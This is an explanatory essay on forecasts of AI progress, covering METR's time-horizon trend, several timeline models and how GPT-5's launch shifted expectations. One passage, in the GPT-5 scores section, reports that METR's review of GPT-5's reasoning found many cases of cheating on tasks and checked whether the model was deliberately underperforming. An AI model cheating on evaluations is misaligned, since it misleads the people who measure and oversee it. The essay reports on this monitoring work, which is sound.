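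Another commenter questioned whether "hard to check" is a fixed category. The commenter argued that language models can grade answers that no simple program can, so the range of trainable tasks should widen as the graders improve, and that models may soon write new training tasks for whatever they do badly. In 2025, Ruthenis expected AI grading to bring only a one-off gain. If he is right, progress on hard-to-check work will depend on how quickly companies can hire experts to produce examples, and it will stay at roughly human speed.

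A commenter in the thread proposed a more direct test. Researchers would train a large model on everything except one deep subject, such as general relativity, then give it a single textbook on that subject and ask for the kind of research help a competent graduate student gives. The commenter expected the model to look things up and calculate well but fail to set up problems in the right terms. The training data for commercial models already includes such textbooks, so the test would require training a new model from scratch.

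## The case that progress is fast and steady

Many researchers accept that training works best where a computer can check the answers, but they see no plateau. Until recently, most of them also doubted that AI would transform its own development within a year or two. Their main evidence against a plateau is METR's time horizon, which kept doubling whether commentators called new models disappointing or revolutionary. They trust that record more than anyone's impression of the latest model.

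Even a constant doubling time is fast, so a lack of acceleration gives governments no reason to relax. With a doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year and 380-fold in five. Models that start out able to do a day's work would be able to do about a year and a half's work five years later. At the pace of 2025, when the horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months, the same growth would take two and a half years.

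### Small releases and large yearly gains

In June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that the next generation of AI models would disappoint. He withdrew the prediction in January 2025 in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*. By then he thought progress had become "illegible". Most people had seen chatbots miscount the Rs in "strawberry", but they had not seen the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, rise from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

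When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the press called it a let-down, Lovely argued in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that reviewers were judging it against rival models a few months old, while remembering GPT-4 against much older technology. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on a model that was already behind what OpenAI had developed, and GPT-4 followed within months, so the public saw several years of progress almost at once. After that, competitors released models nearly as soon as they had trained them, so each step looked small.

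Lovely therefore compared models released years apart, using close relatives of GPT-4 where the original had no score.

| Measure | GPT-4 or a relative | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of leading benchmarks | 25 out of 100 | 69 out of 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | nearly 97% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| Cost of processing a million tokens (words or parts of words) | $37.50 | $3.44 |
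| METR's 50% time horizon | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The mathematics row is the least fair comparison, because it compares a premium version of GPT-5, using OpenAI's own figure, with an ordinary model. But the table also understates the gain in one respect, because it uses GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o for comparison, and both are newer than GPT-4.

A New Scientist reporter who saw only modest gains had pointed Lovely to two older tests. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93%. GPT-4's scores left too little room on either test for a second jump of the same size.

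On METR's measure, the horizon grew slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely conceded a "relative slowdown" because the horizon grew 33-fold over the first gap and only 27-fold over the second, but the second gap was shorter. By his count the gaps lasted 34 and 29 months, so the horizon doubled every 6.7 months in the first and every 6.1 months in the second.

Lovely's other concession, which is harder to answer, is that later gains of the same measured size may make fewer new things possible, since fewer remain. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, while its successors could follow them well, which turned a curiosity into a product.

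### Greenblatt's reply to Anthropic

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, independently carry out tasks lasting days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. That November, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%.

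He first tried to make the forecast checkable. He defined powerful AI as AI that could do virtually all AI research and development without people, nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies and labs, and the great majority of remote office jobs. The forecast would have failed if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the months in between, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that it ended in March 2027. His milestones are based on the length of ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company that models complete more often than not. The last column below follows from his milestones, assuming an eight-hour working day and taking his "many months" to mean six.

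| Date | Length of task | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.5 hours | |
| March 2026 | one day | 2 months |
| June 2026 | two weeks | 4 weeks |
| September 2026 | many months | 25 days |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | |

Nothing on record came close to this. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had put the actual doubling time at about 135 days that year and 210 days historically.

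He read METR's trend as implying that models would reach a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026. That is a doubling roughly every six months from GPT-5 onward. He guessed that horizons on a company's own messier tasks were half as long as on METR's. So he expected models to manage about a day's work inside an AI company by December 2026, with research engineers working 1.75 times as fast as they would without AI. The timeline he had written for Anthropic reached that point in March.

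Greenblatt considered three reasons progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development before automating it fully, but he estimated that even if engineers became ten times as fast, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. Growth could turn superexponential, but almost all of the effect would have to arrive within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could help, but he thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happened about once a decade.

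He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. Models could hardly do multi-step programming eighteen months earlier, and someone who had watched them become decent at it might expect them to master it in another eighteen. Partly for that reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. Even if that happened, he thought powerful AI could be another one to four years away. The last missing skills tend to be hard ones, and AI has often needed more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.

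### The forecast in December 2026

Anthropic's deadline hasn't passed, but progress on task length is far behind its forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Staff chose which tasks to delegate, so these aren't the random engineering tasks Greenblatt had in mind, but that difference can hardly explain the gap between a few hours and many months. The result also falls short of the full day that Greenblatt himself expected.

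Work that calls for judgement is further behind still. METR added some tasks of this kind to its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A system that fits Anthropic's description, rivalling Nobel laureates in most fields, shouldn't fail at either task, though the proofs of 2026 suggest that models may already meet that standard in mathematics.

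Greenblatt's forecasts were too cautious on other measures. In May, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the horizon he had forecast for December arrived at least seven months early. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring, he estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, close to his forecast for the end of the year.

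His largest error was about big software projects that a computer can easily check and that need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By April, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the ratio at around 20. In his own trials, models did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on such projects. He explained that a model can write its own tests and keep improving its work against them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster.

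Anthropic's date still looks wrong, but probably by less than Greenblatt thought. Even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most aggressive in the field, gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Kwa's simple model

Greenblatt extended a trend by hand, while Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time horizon paper, built a small model of what drives progress in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He started from the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters, and cut it to eight. One parameter in the larger model sets whether the time horizon grows superexponentially, and changing it could move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather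 lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that parameter, so he left the time horizon out of his model.

The model has three equations:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much researchers and computing power contribute. AI can do a fraction f of AI research tasks, and E is the level of C × S at which f reaches one half.

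People in the model work only on the tasks AI can't do, so their effort goes twice as far if AI does half of the tasks and a hundred times as far if it does 99%. Research output rises much less. With α at 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in effective labour multiplies output by about 3.2. More research raises efficiency, which increases the share of tasks AI can do and so raises research output again. The parameter β counteracts this loop by making each improvement harder to find than the one before.

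Kwa took his inputs from other models and from asking around, and calls them educated guesses. He assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks. He also assumed that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that the number of researchers would double each year until 2029, then rise by 10% a year. He ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In the median run, AI could do 99% of AI research by 2032.

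Two parameters, β and v, affect that date far more than the others. The second, v, sets how quickly better models lead to more automation. For AI to go from doing 50% of the tasks to doing 73%, C × S has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so that factor could be anything from 4.5 to 67. At the start, C × S grows 13-fold a year. If that pace continued from 37.5% automation, a rough calculation puts 99% automation at the start of 2029 with the lowest value of 1/v, in late 2031 with the middle one, and in 2034 with the highest.

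Kwa assumed that capability never grows superexponentially, that AI never does quite all of the work, and that no amount of extra effort on one task makes up for a shortfall on another. These assumptions all push the predicted date later. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hit a wall or somebody deliberately slowed it. That is a strong claim to base on about 15 hours of work, and he couldn't check the model against the past because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

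### Why the trend might mislead

A regular pattern in one measure isn't guaranteed to continue. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 task set. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

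The slope of the trend on METR's kind of task has held up under at least one serious check. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that every variation in how to treat the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results on other kinds of work are quite different. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

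A trend can also hold only because companies keep spending more. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, cites research that computing power had historically grown three- to fourfold a year and that time horizons had grown at the same rate. If growth in computing power drives growth in time horizons, the trend will slow when companies can no longer multiply their computing power, even if their methods work as well as ever. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years. The post also discusses whether the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time boost from reinforcement learning. Even if it was, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have.

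People who think progress is accelerating have the opposite complaint, that forecasters who rely on the trend keep guessing too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The February result was weak evidence of acceleration, because its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that includes the 6.4 or so that the old seven-month trend would have predicted. The readings above 16 hours in May were harder to reconcile with that trend.

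### Since November 2026

The largest challenge to the steady view came on 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. An estimate near 1.1 gives little reason to abandon the steady view.

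Many researchers changed their views, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra is the clearest case. In the spring, her median estimate for when AI would contribute more to AI research than all the humans in the field was early 2030. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and inferred that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for that post but doesn't appear to have published new probabilities of his own.

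Kwa doesn't seem to have revised his date either. METR's *Notes*, which runs to mid-November, includes a July piece in which he argued that coding agents were already making individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. He says others at METR disputed that conclusion. A gain of that size is roughly consistent with his model, whose middle values give just under a doubling by mid-2026. Cotra's tenfold gain fits less well, because in Kwa's equations it requires AI to do at least 90% of the work, and at the constant pace used above, the middle values don't reach that share until about the start of 2029.

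Steady growth from here would not delay the predicted dates by much. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if Anthropic's recent pace continued with no further acceleration, then by the end of 2027 a company would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

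## The case that progress is speeding up

Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in the spring of 2026 most people who argued about AI progress were asking whether it had hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley were asking whether it was exponential or superexponential. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos Preview, which looked like six months of progress in two on the company's own index. Todd thought an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. Anthropic might have been catching up on some benchmarks, or it might have done one unusually large training run and be unable to keep increasing its computing power at that rate. He expected something like human-level general AI in three to four years if existing trends continued, and thought an acceleration could bring it in one or two.

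### Todd's five indicators

Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months. Some have since moved in the direction he associated with acceleration, and others have turned out to be poor tests.

Todd's favourite benchmark was METR's time horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about one hour at 80% reliability. METR's results had tracked Anthropic's index fairly well, so he expected Mythos Preview to manage about six hours at 80% reliability and about 40 hours at 50%, although the longest task in METR's collection was 30 hours. METR added Mythos in May with its warning about figures above 16 hours, so the benchmark had become less precise when Todd needed it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Progress on real work looks less dramatic. According to Naam, the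 length of task that models complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Todd also asked whether the next one or two big models would beat the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where outside estimates had put Mythos roughly on trend. The evidence since then comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the index, and what it shows depends on which models an analyst counts. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

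The question was whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Revenue at the leading companies has since exceeded the prediction in *AI 2027*, according to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors.

Todd hoped for better estimates of uplift, the gain in researchers' output from using AI. There are now more estimates, but they disagree more. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos sped up their work about four times. By October their estimate in informal polls was 12 times, according to *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), though Tadepalli doesn't believe the figure. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which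 Tadepalli calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's researchers would still have had an older model to use.

The last indicator was the price of computing power. If AI can do a skilled worker's job, companies should bid up the price of the chips that run it until that price approaches the value of the work. Todd estimated that an H100, a widely used AI chip that rented for about $2 an hour, could run ten workers of GPT-5's ability. An American office worker earns about $50 an hour. Rental prices had historically fallen about 30% a year but had just risen 30% in four months. Todd couldn't tell whether this was the start of a trend or a blip caused by Anthropic's popular coding tools. Even a sustained rise wouldn't by itself show that progress was speeding up, because demand for chips can grow faster than supply without models improving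 any faster. The AI Futures Project doesn't use chip prices in its later forecasts.

### Why the doubling time might shrink

Todd reported that many people expect METR's time horizon to eventually grow superexponentially. They think long tasks are hard mainly because an agent has to plan and to notice and fix its own mistakes. An agent that can do this for several weeks may need little more to keep going for several months.

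A calculation shows why error correction could matter so much. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each working day of making a mistake that ruins the project. It finishes a two-week job (ten working days) 60% of the time, but a six-month job (about 125 working days) almost never. If it learns to repair nine in ten of those mistakes, the daily risk falls to 0.5%, and it finishes the two-week job 95% of the time and the six-month job 53% of the time. This one improvement lengthens its 50% time horizon tenfold, from about 14 working days to 138.

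A single such improvement gives a one-time gain. Growth is superexponential only if doublings keep getting easier, for example because each one requires fewer new skills than the last. The table compares a constant doubling time of four months with one that starts at four months and shrinks by 10% after each doubling.

| Time elapsed | Growth with constant doubling time | Growth with shrinking doubling time |
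|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | about 400-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | nearly 4 million-fold |

The shrinking doubling times (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on) add up to 40 months. At that point the time horizon becomes infinite, which in practice would mean that the agent could do a task of any length. For the first year, however, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart with measurements as imprecise as METR's. Forecasters can therefore agree about all the data so far and still disagree by many years about when AI will automate research.

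A reader of Todd's essay, who had turned against the argument over the previous six months, replied that a junior software developer may learn to build a major feature over several weeks with little supervision without becoming as good as a senior colleague at planning and guiding a million-line project over months or years. If longer tasks keep requiring skills that can't be learned from shorter ones, there is no reason for the doubling time to shrink.

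The objection is strong for some long tasks and weak for others. In Greenblatt's trials of big, easily checked software projects, models did months of useful work, which suggests that persistence and error correction can accomplish a lot when a program can reveal the mistakes. But a senior developer's bad decision about how to organise a project may not show up for a year, and no test would catch it sooner.

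The curve is also hard to believe at its far end. After three years in the example above, the time horizon doubles every 12 days, which leaves little time to train a new model between doublings. People learn while they work on a ten-year project, but a trained model can do so only to a limited extent. The AI Futures Project accepted a related point in August 2026, when it changed its forecasting model to account for the training that each new method requires, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

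In 2025 Greenblatt mainly doubted that the effect would begin soon, but by the following spring he was less doubtful. In comments under the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), someone who is almost certainly Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median date for full automation of AI research. Another commenter calculated that if the 80% time horizon kept doubling every 125 days, it would reach one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had previously expected. The commenter asked why his median had moved by two years. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself, and an earlier start to superexponential growth.

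### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence, all within 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would happen by then, so the authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of its probability on later years. Eli Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

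In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone, the Automated Coder, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo in February 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Uplift, or how much AI helps researchers, was well behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of what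 it was when the scenario began.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the time horizon was either on schedule or far behind it, depending on which curve they used. The graph published with *AI 2027* forecast an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter pointed out in reply to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. But the curve contained an error, and progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model they had meant to show.

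By early April, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They gave several reasons. METR had released its new task set and measured Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half, instead of every five and a half. Coding agents had also become much more useful and popular. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a little weight, too, to the fact that researchers at AI companies were standing by their predictions of early automation.

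Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total shift.

On a steady trend, even the lower requirement wouldn't be met by mid 2028. Opus 4.6 stood at roughly one hour at 80% reliability, and getting from there to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings. At four months each, they would finish in late 2029. Kokotajlo's date is therefore plausible only if doublings get faster, whether because long tasks stop demanding new skills or because AI speeds up its own development.

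Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) knew how much depended on this assumption. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They assumed that the gain over working without AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the gain doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. With the doubling time of about three and a half months that they derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the milestone would arrive in late 2027.

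They also made forecasts from revenue and from time horizons. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first. Overall, their dates became only slightly earlier, and they now judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

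The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, because a company would have to prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They inferred from METR's report that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

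They estimated the new date in several ways. Extrapolating models' research taste (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running their old model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by the amount they inferred from METR. Such runs were very unlikely under the model, so this date depends on unusual combinations of assumptions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They were unsure why their model had been wrong.

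### Late updates and overreactions

When METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this had obviously been happening and that he was surprised so many people were surprised, including METR's own staff. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, but the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz thought it was probably wise for people to revise their views substantially, but said that anyone who needed to had made a mistake earlier.

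He is right that much of the evidence was public. But the companies had also made claims that now look wrong, such as Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and they benefit from appearing close to a breakthrough. It was reasonable to give their statements limited weight, and to change one's view more when outsiders with access to internal data reached a similar conclusion. His criticism applies better to forecasters who had put the chance of such a result at a few per cent, because they had been confident, not just cautious.

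Mowshowitz (2026) did not go as far as the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people expected full superintelligence that year. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli has a stronger version of that worry. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but decided two weeks later that people were updating too quickly and that their updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters move their dates sharply after a dramatic report or release, they should also move them back gradually when months pass without one. Tadepalli also pointed to evidence that doesn't fit well with the idea of a company using its own AI to pull far ahead of its competitors. Google had seemed to be out of the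 race, but its newest Gemini models had largely closed the gap between publicly released models, even though its reported progress in automating research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. Its record also shows that impressions of a quiet period can be unreliable. In *sorenj's Shortform*, sorenj recalled that the second half of 2025 felt slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, and Kokotajlo said publicly at one point that he had lengthened his timelines. Yet METR's measurements stayed close to the scenario's intended track. The project shortened its forecasts in April partly because the newest models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024.

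Kokotajlo's practice of checking events against a written scenario offers some protection against giving too much weight to major releases, because months without one count equally. In August this method put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if they continued at 60%. A November calculation put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario, but it relied on a single measure at a single company, while the August figure averaged many measures.

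## How the launch of GPT-5 moved forecasts in opposite directions

Forecasters who disagree often have different evidence in mind, which makes it hard to tell why they disagree. The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is a useful exception because everyone was looking at the same few numbers in the same week. Some concluded that AI would take longer to automate research than they had thought, some kept their forecasts, and others suspected that language models had nearly finished improving.

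### The scores

GPT-5 set new time-horizon records, but the gains were modest, at about a quarter. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with the previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4, which had shared the record.

Forecasters had expected a slightly longer time horizon. The median forecast was about 2.75 hours both on LessWrong and on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, according to a comment in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage. The day before the launch, Manifold's prices implied a 35% chance of a result as low as the actual one. The LessWrong forecast was based on o3's horizon of about an hour and a half, doubled for the four months since o3's release and then reduced slightly because early reports about GPT-5 were lukewarm.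 In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours.

These misses are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement, which ran from 1 to 4.5 hours. METR also found that some of GPT-5's failures were spurious. Leaving those out would have raised the horizon to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what forecasters on LessWrong and Manifold had expected. There was some reason to worry that the measurement was too high or too low. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating.

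People in the Hacker News thread disagreed about what the number meant. One wrote that "only" 2 hours 15 minutes made a fast takeoff less likely, and another asked whether it wasn't what everyone had expected. A third placed it close to the superexponential line on a chart inspired by *AI 2027*. On Manifold, traders argued about whether growth had slowed since o3. One calculated that the horizon had doubled every 6.5 months between o3 and GPT-5, much slower than the recent four-month pace. Another answered that o3 had been slightly above the four-month trend line, so any comparison starting there would make progress to the next model look slow.

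Results on other tests were mixed. The scores below are current data from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, and the table's last column gives the best score any model has reached since.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 147 | 145 | 173 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10% | 16% | 5% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 86% | 87% | 85% | 97% |
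| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 91% | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 22% | no score | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5 ranked first of the 136 models that Epoch tracked at the time, but by a narrow margin, and Grok 4 clearly beat it on ARC-AGI-2. Wildeford noted that GPT-5 also scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified when Epoch ran the test. On his favourite benchmark for research and analysis, GPT-5 led by less than the margin of error. He also consulted people with a good record of judging models in their own fields. Daniel Litt saw no noticeable improvement in mathematics, and an expert election forecaster did not find the model good at that task.

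OpenAI had raised expectations well above this. Altman promoted the launch with a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. Zvi Mowshowitz mocked the picture in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He called GPT-5 "a good, but not great, model" and thought its most valuable improvement was that it made fewer things up. More than 4,000 people signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

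How big the step looked also depended on which model a person had been using. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes a family of models, including a fast one that succeeded GPT-4o and a reasoning one that succeeded o3. In ChatGPT, software chose between them for each question. Someone who had never tried a reasoning model could see a much larger change than an expert who already used o3 every day, provided the software sent their question to the reasoning model.

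### What people concluded

Wildeford thought GPT-5 was in line with existing trends and disappointed only people with unrealistic expectations. He kept his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2033, but gave up the hypothesis that companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly during 2025. Some people had drawn that conclusion after OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, with results far beyond expectations. Wildeford argued that if the hypothesis were true, GPT-5 should have leapt ahead, and it had not. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* took a similar view, describing progress as "very alive and well" but arguments for an exponential takeoff as "very strained".

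A reader of Wildeford's post argued that a result that lands on the trend should move the median forecast for AGI later, rather than leave it unchanged. Such a result should make a forecaster more certain without changing the average date they expect. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the average later than the median. When the spread narrows, the two move closer together, so if the average stays the same, the median should move later. The reader expected this effect to be very small.

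Other people judged GPT-5 against the time and money spent on it. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Gary Marcus wrote that almost three years and many billions of dollars had produced a model that was "still part of the pack". A commenter on the EA Forum argued that OpenAI had spent two years and untold billions trying to build something much bigger and more capable than GPT-4, and had failed. The commenter thought that if this was the best OpenAI could offer under the name GPT-5, returns on investment were diminishing massively.

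The usual reply was that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 as a fast, cheap and easy-to-use product for the 98% of ChatGPT's users who paid nothing, not as an attempt at a giant model. On this view, the launch reveals little about what a much larger training run would achieve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) later supported the factual part of this reply, estimating that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

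The commenter had anticipated this reply and asked why OpenAI hadn't made a much larger model. Epoch AI thought OpenAI could get more for its money by improving the later stages of training on a smaller model, and that competitors had left it no time to do the same on a bigger one. That explains the model's size well but only partly answers a complaint about money. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and training was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The commenter's claim about capability is weaker. GPT-5's time horizon was 27 times as long as GPT-4's, so any decline in returns began from a very high level.

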